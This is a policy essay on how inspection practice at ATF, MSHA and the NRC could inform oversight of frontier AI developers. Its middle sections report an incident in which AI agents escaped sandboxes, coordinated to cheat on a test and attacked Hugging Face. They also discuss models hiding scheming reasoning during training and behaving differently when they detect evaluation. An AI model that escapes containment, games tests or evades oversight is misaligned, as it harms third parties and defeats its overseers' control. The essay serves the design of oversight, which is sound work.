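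ATF falls much further short of its goal for gun dealers. In fiscal 2002 it inspected about 4.5% of licensees, a pace at which it would take 22 years to reach them all. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ Risk-Based Inspection* (2023) counted 6,660 compliance inspections in fiscal 2021, or 5.1% of the roughly 131,000 licensees. The pandemic held the number down, and the average from late 2010 to early 2022 was about 7.4%. These rates also slightly understate how often ATF inspects businesses, because they include collectors, whom it seldom inspects. If collectors made up the same share of licensees in 2021 as in 2025, the agency inspected about 8% of businesses that year, compared with the 33% that a three-year cycle would require.

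The auditors found 2,275 active licensees that had not been inspected in more than ten years. Of the 55,239 first visited as applicants since late 2010, only a third had received a compliance inspection after that visit.

ATF blames a lack of resources and a growing gun trade for its infrequent inspections of gun dealers. The way Congress wrote the laws probably matters too. ATF must decide on a license application within 60 days, and its policy is to visit the applicant first. In fiscal 2021 its investigators made 15,182 of these visits, more than twice the number of compliance inspections. ATF must also inspect explosives licensees at least once every three years, so routine gun inspections are the easiest for an overstretched office to postpone.

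### Choosing whom to visit

Since ATF cannot visit every dealer, it tries to pick the risky ones. Under its Top 100 program, each of 25 regional divisions names four dealers a year that it must inspect. The divisions look at how many of a dealer's guns police have recovered and traced, how many of those traces involve gangs, and how many of its customers failed background checks. Between fiscal 2018 and 2021 they named 397 dealers and inspected 362 of them.

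About 76% of these inspections led to a report of violations, a warning or something stronger, compared with 33% of all inspections. So the divisions seem to find rule-breakers more often than ATF's other methods do. But only four of the inspections ended in a recommendation to revoke the license. An ATF official pointed out that a shop can follow every rule and still sell many guns that later turn up at crime scenes. The program selects dealers partly by the harm done with guns they sold, but the inspector can only check whether the dealer obeyed the law.

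ATF had never tested whether its warning signs work, and officials told the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that the signs were self-evident. A proper test would require ATF to inspect some dealers at random and compare the results. ATF also schedules follow-up inspections when it finds serious violations or doubts that a dealer will correct them, but it did not complete 56% of those in the auditors' sample.

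An AI inspectorate could visit every frontier developer because there are so few. But it would have to choose what to examine at each one, because nobody could read every log or test every saved version of a model. It would also need a way to pick out smaller firms that might have crossed the compute threshold without saying so. The inspectorate would be wise to choose some of the logs, model versions and smaller firms at random, so that it could learn whether its ideas about risk were right.

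### The chance of catching a training run

How often inspectors visit an AI developer determines whether they see any training, because a training run may be over by the next visit, whereas a mine is usually still there.

Suppose a developer trains a model at one site for 90 days, and an inspector makes one-day visits there at equal intervals throughout the year. If the developer picks its starting date without regard to the inspections, the chance that a visit falls within the run is the length of the run divided by the time between visits, up to a maximum of 100%. Four visits a year are 91.25 days apart, so the chance is 90/91.25, or 99%. Two visits a year are 182.5 days apart, so the chance is 90/182.5, or 49%.

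Under ATF's approach, by contrast, an agency that visits 7.5% of sites in a year, once each and on a random day, has about a 2% chance of visiting a given site during a given 90-day period (0.075 × 90/365).

The table also includes a 58-day run, the time it took to reach the American compute threshold in the earlier example. The last column shows the results for the 90-day run if the inspector picks each date independently at random.

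| Inspection rate | 90-day run, even spacing | 58-day run, even spacing | 90-day run, random dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four visits a year | 99% | 64% | 68% |
| Two visits a year | 49% | 32% | 43% |
| 7.5% of sites visited once a year | 2% | 1% | 2% |

The assumption about the starting date is the weakest one. A developer that knew when two evenly spaced visits were due could fit a 90-day run between them with three months to spare, and quarterly visits would leave just enough room. Random dates would prevent this, but some visits would then fall close together and leave longer gaps elsewhere, so the chance of a visit during the run drops from 99% to 68%. The Mine Act avoids this problem at the gassiest mines by requiring spot inspections at irregular intervals, but so often that 12 or 13 would fall within a 90-day run.

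Inspectors who visit during a training run may still come at the wrong time. In the first week there is little to test, because the model has learned almost nothing. On the last day there may be no time to test the model before staff start using it.

### Following events instead of the calendar

The alternative is to send inspectors when something important happens. The NRC already inspects refueling outages, when a plant shuts down to replace fuel, and its staff designed one of the new radiation inspections for those periods because some of the most hazardous work takes place then. The equivalent moments at an AI company might be the start of a large training run, a new checkpoint, or the first internal use of a model.

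The start of a training run is probably the easiest inspection point to define. The law could require developers to notify the agency before crossing a compute threshold. If a developer rents its machines, the compute provider could often confirm the report. Inspectors could use this visit to check the security around the model weights and agree on a schedule of tests.

Choosing which checkpoints to test is harder, because a developer may save many. Inspectors might test one after each quarter of the planned compute is used, plus any that shows a jump in ability. UK AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI, similarly proposes testing a model when it beats the previous best results during training, and again after release if the developer gives it new tools or makes other significant changes.

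A model's first internal use is hard to date, because staff may try out an unfinished version informally long before anyone declares it ready. A law would need a more definite trigger, such as the first time the model can run programs or reach the company's own systems. Even then the risk would keep changing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests further reviews when a developer gives its AI systems wider permissions, changes how it monitors them, or finds that a safety control has failed.

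Charnock and colleagues also identify the main weakness of this approach, which is that many of these events are visible only inside the company. The agency would depend on the developer to report them promptly, and the two might disagree about whether a change was big enough to trigger an inspection. A developer that wanted to avoid an inspection could define routine changes broadly.

Mining law has two partial answers. An operator must notify MSHA within 15 minutes of realizing that someone has died or has suffered an injury that could well be fatal. The miners' representative, or any miner at a mine without one, can also demand an immediate inspection by giving written notice of a suspected violation or danger, and MSHA must keep the miner's name from the operator. California's protections for AI whistleblowers do not require any official to inspect. Adding a right to demand an inspection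 would be useful, since staff are likely to know about a worrying model before anyone else.

Event-based visits would work best on top of a minimum schedule, because inspectors on scheduled visits could find runs and internal uses that the company had failed to report. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously, with special investigations after serious incidents, and they regard periodic visits as a stopgap.

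### The Hugging Face incident

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 strengthened the case for inspecting early. OpenAI was testing models internally in sandboxes, which are computing environments closed off from other systems. The models escaped and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Jackson and Ford (2026) reported in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 AI agents, or copies of a model working on tasks by themselves, had used a message board to cooperate across their separate sandboxes while trying to cheat on a test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face to look for the answers.

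OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board.

OpenAI afterwards let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

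Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test of the finished model could not have caught the incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model shortly before its public release, when the company's own staff may have been using it for months. Apollo adds that much of the risk depends on the controls around a model, such as whether the company monitors every use of it, and a test of the model alone does not examine those controls.

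A pre-release test, however good, cannot prevent damage that a model does before it is tested.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) also gives a more speculative reason for inspecting models during training: they might scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. A model might reveal such goals in its written reasoning halfway through training, then learn to hide them or stop writing them down. An inspector with the intermediate checkpoints could still see them. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this, and that nobody had yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments. It also intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

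There is some evidence that tests can miss important problems. Charnock and colleagues cite work on OpenAI's o3 model, which mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation about 2% of the time early in one stage of training and more than 20% of the time later in that stage. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. They also describe Hacker-Opus, an Anthropic model that was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, even though Anthropic's automated checks had not detected severe misalignment in it. Neither example proves that earlier testing would have succeeded, but both are reasons not to rely on a single final test.

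Early inspection doesn't have to slow a company down. Testing a finished model delays its release for as long as the test takes, but Apollo expects that evaluators could study checkpoints while training continues.

Still, arriving early would not have been enough at OpenAI. Its own staff saw one of the warning signs in May. An inspector in the building that week would also have had to find out about the message board, understand what it meant and persuade someone to act.

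### Current staffing and who pays

ATF's 722 investigators each have about 108 gun businesses and 12 explosives licensees to cover. The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant, so the country's 54 plants need at least 108 of them, plus the specialists who travel from regional offices. MSHA has to complete far more visits than either agency: almost 20,000 mandatory inspections a year, calculated from the auditors' figures, not counting spot inspections at gassy mines.

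Nuclear companies pay for much of their own oversight. The NRC charges them for work on individual licenses, including inspections, and charges annual fees for more general costs, though by law the fees don't cover some of its spending. Taxpayers provide most of the funding for MSHA and ATF. With the NRC's fees, the public doesn't have to subsidize inspections of a profitable industry, but plant owners have a direct financial reason to lobby for fewer inspection hours.

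Fees would suit frontier AI well, because the companies are few and rich. They would also protect inspectors' independence better than letting developers choose and pay their own evaluators, because the government would set the charge and a company could not reduce it by hiring someone more lenient.

### How many inspectors AI would need

The best available guide to the work inside a developer is a recent trial at OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people from Apollo Research would work within the company for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the company's control over them during training, evaluation and internal use. METR's first assessment of this kind, at Anthropic in March 2026, took one person three weeks and covered only part of the company's monitoring of its AI agents.

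A low estimate might start with five developers, each with a permanent team of six inspectors, for a total of 30. If each developer uses three large data centers, there are 15 sites. If three inspectors spent a week at each site four times a year, they would work 480 hours per site and 7,200 in all. An inspector who also has to travel, train and write reports might manage 1,200 hours of direct inspection a year, so the data centers would need six more inspectors, bringing the total to 36.

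A high estimate assumes ten developers with five data centers each. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to cover three areas: how the company monitors its AI agents, what limits it places on them, and whether its models are aligned. If each area needs a team of six at each developer, that makes 180 people. If each of the 50 data centers got the 2,012 hours that a nuclear plant received before the cuts, the work would take another 84 people, for a total of 264.

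These figures leave out managers, lawyers and laboratory staff, and the number of data centers is a guess. Even so, the high estimate of 264 inspectors is little more than a third of the number of investigators at ATF. If each inspector cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, all 264 would cost about $106 million a year, or less than $11 million per developer.

Finding qualified inspectors would be harder than paying for them. Most of the inspectors in both estimates work at the developers' offices, where the job requires rare skills. Charnock and colleagues think that judging whether today's alignment methods will work on more capable models takes expertise comparable to a senior alignment researcher's. Few people have this expertise, and the companies they would inspect can usually pay them far more than the government can.

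Apollo also says that outsiders cannot learn to assess a frontier training run without access to one, but developers hesitate to grant access to people who have not yet learned. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, even established evaluators such as Apollo, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack the time and model access they need for rigorous tests. Apollo suggests starting with older training runs, whose secrets are worth less to competitors, or with a small part of the data from a current run.

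An agency could ease the shortage by dividing the work. Technicians and security auditors, who are much easier to hire than alignment researchers, can count accelerators and check seals or access logs at a data center. The few specialists could then concentrate on the models. A team shared across developers could use what it learned at one to inspect the next, provided it protected each company's secrets.

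The agency would also have to stop other duties from taking up its inspectors' time, as license applications do at ATF. The same may happen at the NRC, which expects many more applications for new reactors. Its commissioners want regional inspectors to learn licensing work as the agency shifts resources away from oversight. In September 2026 GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a review by Congress's audit office, called on the NRC to improve how it assesses its workforce needs. If Congress created a license for frontier AI and made the same staff responsible for licensing and inspection, developers waiting for approval would press them to process applications, while hardly anyone in the industry would press for inspections.

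## Warning and surprise

An inspector who comes four times a year will learn little if the business puts everything in order before each visit. The three agencies try to prevent this in different ways. The mining rules are the strictest, yet they failed badly at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine where 29 people died in 2010. Surprise probably matters less in a data center than in a mine, because much of the evidence in a data center would still be there if the inspector called ahead.

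### The notice rules

Section 103(a) of the Mine Act forbids giving anyone advance notice of a safety inspection (*30 USC 813*). Section 110(e) makes giving such notice a crime, punishable by up to a $1,000 fine and six months in prison (U.S. Code, *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*).

MSHA's *Program Policy Manual* still allows some warnings. If a miner reports an imminent danger, the agency has to tell the operator at once, which in effect announces the visit. An inspector may also arrange a meeting time for a night shift, so that company and miner representatives can come along, or examine a mine's power system during planned downtime. These arrangements need a supervisor's approval, and the meeting place should not reveal which part of the mine the inspector will visit.

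The NRC has resident inspectors at every operating plant, so it has less reason to hide the date of a visit than where in the plant an inspector is going. Under the rule that FindLaw reproduces, a reactor's owner must make sure that employees and contractors do not tell others at the site that an inspector has arrived or is present, unless the inspector asks them to. *NRC Inspectors* (Screnci, 2017) reports that the NRC has cited plants because workers tipped off their colleagues. In it, Paul Cataldo, then the senior resident inspector at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, says he has more confidence in what he is reading when the company did not know he would ask for it. The NRC also announces some inspections in advance.

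ATF generally gives gun dealers no notice of a compliance inspection. Its investigators come during business hours to the dealer's premises and sometimes to off-site storage. But no law forbids ATF from calling ahead, and it used to do so. In 2015 Ficaretta and Reeves wrote in *Compliance Inspections Under the Gun Control Act* that the agency usually made an appointment so that someone would be there to open the door and find the records. Teresa Ficaretta had been a lawyer at ATF for 26 years.

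The business hours are those the dealer listed on the license application, and courts have excluded evidence that investigators gathered outside them. A dealer who opens only two evenings a week therefore has a good idea of when an inspector might come.

### The explosion at Upper Big Branch

On April 5, 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners and injured two at the Upper Big Branch mine, which was run by Performance Coal Company, a subsidiary of Massey Energy. It was the worst American coal mine disaster in 40 years. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) concluded that the explosion probably began at the longwall shearer, a machine that moves rotating cutting drums along the coal face. Worn cutting bits struck sandstone and ignited methane, and seven of the water sprays that should have cooled the rock were missing.

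The methane had built up because of poor airflow. Massey had installed one row of extra roof supports in a nearby airway instead of the two its plan required, and part of the roof had fallen in. About two minutes after the first ignition, the flame reached a larger pocket of gas. The explosion was small, but it set fire to coal dust that the company had let pile up throughout the mine. Mines are supposed to spread crushed rock over coal dust to stop it from burning, and Massey had spread far too little. The blast killed people almost a mile from where it started.

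Inspectors had visited the mine regularly and without notice. But the guards at the front gate, a good distance from the mine, would announce them over the radio. One former guard said he waited until the inspectors had driven through before radioing. Dispatchers passed the warning underground, and managers told the dispatchers there would be consequences if they did not.

The crews then redirected air from elsewhere in the mine to the section where the inspector was heading, and spread rock dust along the way, before the inspector arrived. If they could not fix a hazard quickly enough, the foreman shut the section down so that the inspector would not see it operating. KACU (2013) reported that many coal mines are so big and deep that managers have time to make these changes even after a surprise arrival. In a deep mine, a ban on announcing the date of an inspection therefore also has to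 forbid warnings while the inspector travels from the gate to the coal face.

The company also hid hazards by leaving them out of its official records. Federal rules required it to record every hazard in examination books that inspectors and miners could read. Some hazards, including the removal of water sprays from the shearer, appeared in production and maintenance reports that managers kept for internal use but not in the official books. Miners testified that managers pressured them to leave hazards out of the books. MSHA had a hotline for anonymous complaints, but nobody used it to report underground conditions at Upper Big Branch in roughly the four years before the explosion. Miners told investigators that they feared losing their jobs.

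### What the inspectors missed

An internal review by MSHA (2012) found that the agency's inspectors had completed six regular inspections and cited 684 violations in the 18 months before the explosion. In fiscal 2009 the mine received more citations and orders for "unwarrantable failure" to follow safety standards than any other mine in the country. Inspectors therefore found many violations despite the warnings.

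However, the inspectors overlooked some of the hazards that led to the disaster. They skipped parts of the mine, including, on the last regular inspection, areas through which the explosion later spread. They went through the airway with the missing roof supports four times without citing the company for them. They often judged by eye whether there was enough rock dust, although studies had shown that this was unreliable. They also made little use of the official examination books, which contained hundreds of entries from the last four months about hazards the company had not corrected. All but one of the lead inspectors had joined MSHA after 2006, and the most experienced had been there for 52 months.

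The reviewers found no evidence that these failings had caused the explosion. They came from outside the district's enforcement staff but worked for MSHA, the agency they were reviewing. Surprise would not have solved all of these problems. No crew could install a row of roof supports in the time it took an inspector to travel underground, and inspectors could read the entries in the books whether or not the mine had warning of their visit.

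The agency had also done little about the warnings. According to the full review by MSHA (2012), five inspectors had suspected that staff were alerting miners underground, but none issued a citation for it. One was reading the mine's record books when he heard a guard announce "MSHA on property" over the radio. He and a colleague told a guard to stop, and the colleague informed their supervisors. Nationwide, MSHA had cited coal mine operators for advance notice only 11 times in five years. In as many as ten of those cases, someone had first expressly told the operator not to give notice. The agency's policy covered how its own staff should keep a visit secret, but not what a guard or dispatcher was forbidden to say.

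In March 2010 a district supervisor who was worried about the mine's ventilation had tried inspecting the airflow in three areas at once. This was harder to defeat, because a company cannot improve the airflow in one section by diverting air from another if inspectors are in both. After the explosion, MSHA reminded operators of the ban and began allowing inspectors to refuse electronic tracking underground, because a company could use it to follow them.

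### The convictions

The criminal investigation led to five convictions, according to the Justice Department's *Former Massey Energy CEO Sentenced to a Year in Federal Prison*. Hughie Stover, the mine's head of security, had told investigators that guards did not announce inspectors, although he had ordered them to. The guards had also logged the inspectors' arrivals. In January 2011, during the investigation, Stover had another guard throw the logs away, but FBI agents found them in a dumpster that nobody had emptied. Judge Cogburn (2012), in *United States of America v. Hughie Elbert Stover*, upheld his 36-month sentence.

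Gary May, the mine's superintendent, was sentenced to 21 months in prison for conspiring to obstruct MSHA. The Justice Department's *Former Upper Big Branch Mine Superintendent Sentenced To Prison* reports that he admitted using code phrases to warn of inspections and ordering someone to falsify an examination book. He had also told miners to rewire a methane detector so that a machine could run illegally. David Hughart, who ran a different group of Massey mines, received 42 months for similar offenses, according to the Justice Department's *Goodwin Announces Former Massey Executive Sentenced To 42 Months In Prison*. MSHA reports that another former employee had faked a foreman's license and lied to investigators.

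A jury convicted Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanor, and acquitted him of the other charges. He received the maximum sentence for the offense, a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. Judge Wynn upheld the verdict in *United States of America v. Donald L. Blankenship* (2017). A magistrate judge later recommended overturning it because prosecutors had withheld evidence, but the trial judge and the appeals court concluded that the evidence would not have changed the outcome. The Supreme Court declined to hear his challenge (*U.S. Supreme Court spurns coal executive's challenge to mine-explosion conviction*, 2022).

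MSHA also fined the company $10.8 million, which it called the largest penalty in its history. MSHA's *Performance Coal Company* (2011) lists the advance warnings among the violations that contributed to the disaster.

The long prison sentences depended on general laws against conspiracy, lying to officials and destroying evidence. The Mine Act's own penalty for giving advance notice of an inspection is much weaker, and the warnings continued. In March 2012 MSHA described three recent cases, including one in which a truck driver had reportedly radioed a warning to a mine. Joseph Main, the head of the agency, said the penalties did not seem sufficient to deter people.

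In 2015 workers at a Virginia mine used an underground texting system to warn each other about federal and state inspectors and the company's own auditors. Their employer, Mill Branch Coal, pleaded guilty and paid $260,538, a sum that also settled other penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Coal Company Pleads Guilty to Providing Advance Notice of MSHA Inspections* (2017).

Careless warnings can break the law as well. Ezel's *FMSHRC ALJ decision Docket LAKE 2018-277 M* describes how an inspector asked the control room of an iron ore plant to find him an escort, and the operator broadcast the request to the whole department. In 2019 a judge ruled that the broadcast was illegal notice of an inspection, even without proof that anyone had hidden a hazard. The penalty was $132. A frontier developer would hardly notice such a fine, so an AI law that banned warnings would need much higher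 penalties. It would also have to specify what guards and other staff may say when an inspector arrives.

### How long evidence lasts in a data center

The warnings at Upper Big Branch mainly helped crews hide conditions they could change within minutes, such as airflow and dust. Surprise inspections of a data center are likewise useful for evidence that can be changed quickly. The table sorts what an inspector might want to see by how long it would normally last.

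| Evidence | Usual lifetime | Value of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, chips and cabling | Months or years | Low |
| Electricity, purchase and billing records | Years, often with copies at other companies | Low |
| Checkpoints and test results | As long as the developer keeps them | Low if the law requires it to keep them |
| Detailed logs of activity on the machines | Days to months, depending on the settings | Moderate |
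| Jobs running at the moment | Seconds to months | High for short jobs |
| How staff supervise models day to day | Can change as soon as people expect a visitor | High |

Large training runs leave lasting traces. If each of the 50,000 accelerators in the earlier example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, together they use 70 megawatts, about as much as 50,000 to 60,000 American homes. Over the 58 days it takes to reach the American compute threshold, they would consume roughly 97,000 megawatt-hours. The electricity company would have a record of this long afterwards, from which inspectors could tell that the machines had been busy but not what they had been doing.

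Other evidence disappears in the ordinary course of business. Detailed logs from thousands of machines take up a lot of storage, so companies often delete them automatically after a set period. A job that runs for an hour may leave only a one-line record.

Staff conduct is probably most like conditions in a mine. A developer may have a written rule that someone must review every alert about its AI agents, or that agents may not reach certain systems without approval. An inspector wants to know whether staff follow such rules on an ordinary day. Staff are likely to be more careful on the day of an announced inspection, even if they don't intend to deceive the inspector.

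### Protected logs and continuous monitoring

Inspectors would have less need for surprise visits if the law required developers to keep certain logs and protect them from later changes. One common method gives each new entry a short code, or fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so altering an old entry would change every fingerprint after it. The company could send the latest fingerprint to the regulator every hour. If anyone rewrote the log afterwards, its fingerprints would no longer match the regulator's copies. The regulator could then announce a visit a week ahead and still find out what the log had recorded on any day before the announcement.

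This also benefits the company, because the fingerprint does not reveal the log's contents. Under continuous monitoring, instruments would instead send readings to the regulator or another outside party all the time. The company would have no unobserved period in which to prepare, but it would send out more information, some of which competitors or thieves might want.

Stover's attempt to destroy the guards' logs by having them thrown into a dumpster would have been pointless if the mine had regularly given copies to someone else. But protecting logs from alteration does not ensure that they are accurate or complete. The mine's managers, for example, kept some hazards out of the examination books from the start.

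Inspectors would therefore still need to arrive unannounced occasionally and compare the log with what the machines and staff are doing. A few visits on random dates would probably be enough, since each would test a record that covers the whole year. An agency with good logs would have less need to enter without a warrant, but it would also find it harder to argue in court that it must be able to.

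### Getting past security

Guards at data centers check visitors' identities, and visitors may need an escort. Nuclear plants have similar controls, and the NRC deals with them by arranging access in advance. Its rule on immediate access covers resident inspectors and others the agency has named as likely to visit. AI companies could also clear a list of inspectors in advance, so that they would know who might come but not when.

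Remote operation is a bigger problem. The engineers who control a training run usually do not work in the data center and may be in another state. They can access the machines in seconds, while an inspector at the gate may need half an hour to reach them. At Upper Big Branch, someone still had to move the air and spread the dust by hand after hearing the warning. A ban on announcing inspectors' arrival would therefore have to cover the developer's remote staff as well as the guards, who may work for a separate compute provider.

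Inspectors could do better by following the model of the three-part ventilation inspection and arriving at the data center and the developer's offices at the same time. The law could require the data center's operator and the developer to preserve their logs from that moment.

Once inside, an inspector will probably look at most of the evidence through a computer account. The company has good reason to log everything the account opens, since the model weights are so valuable. But staff who watched the log live could tell what the inspector was interested in, much as a mine could by tracking an inspector underground. Lawmakers could let the company keep the log but limit who may see it during the inspection.

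Unlike a mine or a reactor, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test, even if the inspection surprised the company.

### The case for making an appointment

Much of an AI inspection would go better with advance notice. Only a handful of people may understand a given training run, and they might be on vacation when an inspector arrives unannounced. ATF made appointments and so avoided the wasted trips that MSHA inspectors sometimes make to idle mines.

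Experiments also take preparation. Before evaluators can test a checkpoint, engineers have to load it onto suitable machines, set up the software and create accounts with the right permissions. The METR and Redwood Research investigation at OpenAI overran even though the company had agreed to it. Inspectors who arrived without warning could spend much of a short visit waiting for access.

Interrupting work is also expensive. If an accelerator costs $2 an hour, halting 50,000 of them for a day wastes $2.4 million. Most inspections would not require a halt, but those that did could wait for scheduled maintenance, as MSHA's electrical examinations sometimes do.

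An agency could announce the date and general purpose of a visit, so that the right people and machines are available, but wait until the day to choose which checkpoints to test, which logs to read and whom to interview. To be sure of passing, the developer would then have to keep all its records in order. Unannounced visits could be short and focus on what changes quickly, especially which jobs are running and how staff are supervising their models.

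## Records, and how inspectors test them

Most inspectors visit a business only a few days a year and rely on its records for the rest. The business keeps those records itself, so an inspector needs something else to check them against, such as the guns on a dealer's shelf or another company's books.

### A gun dealer inspection, step by step

A gun dealer's main record is the acquisition and disposition book, which has one line for each gun. When a gun arrives, the dealer enters its maker, model, serial number, type and caliber, along with the date and the supplier. When the gun leaves, the dealer adds the date and the recipient. *Subpart H—Records*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires dealers to record an arrival by the end of the next business day and a sale within seven days. A line without a recipient is an open entry, and the matching gun should still be in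 the shop.

The second record is Form 4473, which every buyer without a gun license must fill in. Buyers give their name, address, and date and place of birth, and certify that they may legally have a gun and aren't buying it for someone who may not. The dealer checks an identity document, contacts the federal background check system, and notes the date and the response. The dealer also enters the gun's serial number, which links the form to the line in the book.

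The investigator then checks every gun on the premises, as ATF requires, rather than a sample. The investigator reads each serial number and finds its line in the book, then goes through the open entries and looks for the gun that belongs to each. If a gun has no line, the dealer never recorded its arrival. If an open entry has no gun, the dealer may have forgotten to record a sale, but ATF warns dealers that the gun may also be missing.

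To reconcile a dealer's records with its inventory, investigators and the dealer search the paperwork for an explanation of each apparent loss. In fiscal 2012, ATF made more than 13,100 inspections and at first could not account for 85,600 guns. Reconciliation reduced that number to about 11,900, according to ATF's *FFL Compliance Inspections* (2013). It therefore explained about 86% of the apparent losses and left slightly less than one missing gun per inspection. Dealers must report a missing gun to ATF within 48 hours of discovering the loss, and must also tell the local police (ATF).

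Late or faulty entries in their record books were by far the most common violation at ordinary dealers, making up just over half of those that investigators cited between 2016 and 2020. That figure leaves out a few inspections with at least 50,000 violations each. Including them raises the five-year total for all types of licensee from 2.4 million to 67.7 million, probably because a manufacturer that marks its guns wrongly commits a new violation with every gun. Raw counts of violations would be even less informative at an AI company, where one wrong setting could spoil millions of log entries overnight.

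ATF also tests dealers' records between inspections. A dealer who receives a trace request must look up the buyer and reply within 24 hours, usually by telephone. Under ATF's *Responses to requests for information*, the dealer can call a toll-free number to verify that the person asking works for the agency. Each request in effect checks one entry in the dealer's records without warning. Traces far outnumber compliance inspections, so they probably test a busy dealer's records much more often than inspectors' visits do.

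### Explosives

Investigators can't check explosives one by one as they check guns, so the records track quantities. Federal explosives regulations require a daily summary for each magazine, the secure building or container where a company stores its explosives. By the end of the next business day, the company must record how much of each brand went in, how much came out and how much is left. It must also take a physical inventory at least once a year and report any theft or loss to ATF within 24 hours of discovering it. ATF (2019) instructed its investigators to report any unexplained loss of more than 250 pounds, and any break-in in which the thief took nothing.

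An investigator can compare the summary with what is in the magazine, but this won't reveal a theft that happens after explosives are signed out. If a quarry crew signs out 400 pounds, blasts with 350 and steals the rest, the magazine still matches the summary, and the explosives used in the blast can no longer be weighed. The investigator would need a separate record of the blast. Computing time has the same drawback, since nobody can count it once the chips are being used for other work.

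### Records of hazards and mistakes

Gun and explosives records mainly track where things went. Mines and reactors also have to keep records of what is wrong with them.

In an underground coal mine, a certified examiner must check the working areas during the three hours before each shift. The examiner tests for methane, measures the airflow, and records any hazards in a book or computer system that is secure against later changes. The mine keeps these records for at least a year. An MSHA inspector can read that a section had loose roof last Tuesday and go to see whether anyone has fixed it. The inspector can only do this if the examiner wrote the hazard down, and at Upper Big Branch managers kept some hazards out of the official books.

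Mine operators must also investigate every accident, including most unplanned roof falls, and record its cause and how to prevent another. Under the U.S. Code, these accident records are open to "interested persons", and MSHA can demand any other records it reasonably needs, provided it doesn't burden operators unreasonably or ask for the same information twice. A similar power would be very useful in AI, because an agency with only a fixed list of required records could miss important work whenever developers changed how they did it.

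Reactor operators keep a running log of each shift. If a safety pump stops working, they record the time, because the plant's license gives them a limited period to repair it before they must take further action, such as shutting the reactor down. Plants also have a corrective action program, in which staff report anything from a dripping valve to a serious design error. Managers rank each problem by importance and assign someone to fix it. Staff at a plant may file thousands of reports a year. The NRC's resident inspectors read through new reports, pick some that matter for safety, and check whether the staff found the real cause and dealt with it.

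Unlike ATF, which checks every gun in a shop, the NRC can't check everything at a plant. Its *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2025) tells inspectors to choose which equipment and activities to sample according to risk. The agency also relies on performance indicators, figures that the plants report themselves. It lets inspectors read some documents remotely but considers on-site inspection the most effective.

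A list of problems is useful only if staff add to it, and they will be less willing to do so if every entry brings a fine. The NRC therefore usually treats minor violations leniently when the plant has entered them in its program and is correcting them. An inspector may have more reason to worry about a plant with very few entries than one with many.

An AI developer could keep the same kind of list. OpenAI's staff noticed an agent using the message board before the Hugging Face attack. With such a list, they would have entered what they saw and named a person responsible for it. An inspector who read the list a week later could have asked what that person had done. The inspector would not have had to find the message board independently, though the entry would not have guaranteed that anyone understood the danger.

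### What officials may take away

Inspectors cannot always remove the records they are allowed to read. ATF's *Right of entry and examination* allows officers to seize a gun dealer's records only if the records are material evidence of a violation, and ATF must then give the dealer copies within a reasonable time.

Congress has also limited what the government can do with gun records once it has them, because a central collection could become a list of gun owners. Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024) identifies four restrictions:

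- The Justice Department may not spend money on centralizing dealers' acquisition and disposition records.
- No regulation issued since 1986 may require dealers to transfer their records to a government facility or set up a registry of guns, owners or sales.
- The government may not use the background check system to build a registry, except of people whom the law bars from having guns.
- The FBI must destroy identifying information about approved buyers within 24 hours.

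The records therefore stay with the dealers, and ATF asks about one gun at a time. But a dealer who closes without a successor must send the records to ATF within 30 days. ATF held about 1.3 billion images of such records by June 2025 and was receiving 6.8 million more a month, according to its proposal in the Federal Register (2026). Staff can look up a gun by its serial number but can't search for a person's name. In 2016, Congress's audit office found that this system complied with the restrictions on ATF, though it had concerns about some of the agency's other systems.

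The proposal would set a limit of 20 or 30 years on keeping most of these records, including those in ATF's own archive. Since 2022, dealers have had to keep them for as long as they stay in business. ATF notes that 89% of successful traces in fiscal 2024 used records less than 20 years old. The other 11% were 49,920 traces. Parsons (2026), in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, published on a website of the gun control group Everytown, warned that the rule could hinder roughly that many each year. By ATF's figures, a 30-year limit would have preserved the records for about 20,500 of the 49,920.

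A law on AI records would also need to set how long developers must keep them, based on how long harm takes to appear. ATF can measure this for guns. Half of those it traced to a buyer between 2017 and 2021 turned up within about three and a half years of their last known purchase. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, but a hidden flaw from training could surface at any time while the model is in use, so developers should have to keep the training logs at least until they retire the model.

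Nuclear companies worry more about competitors than about registries. A company that gives the NRC a confidential document can ask the agency not to publish it by submitting a sworn statement explaining why publication would do harm. The NRC decides whether the document is a trade secret, and may still release it if the public's need to know outweighs the company's interest in secrecy. The inspector can read the document either way. A federal employee who unlawfully discloses a trade secret can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

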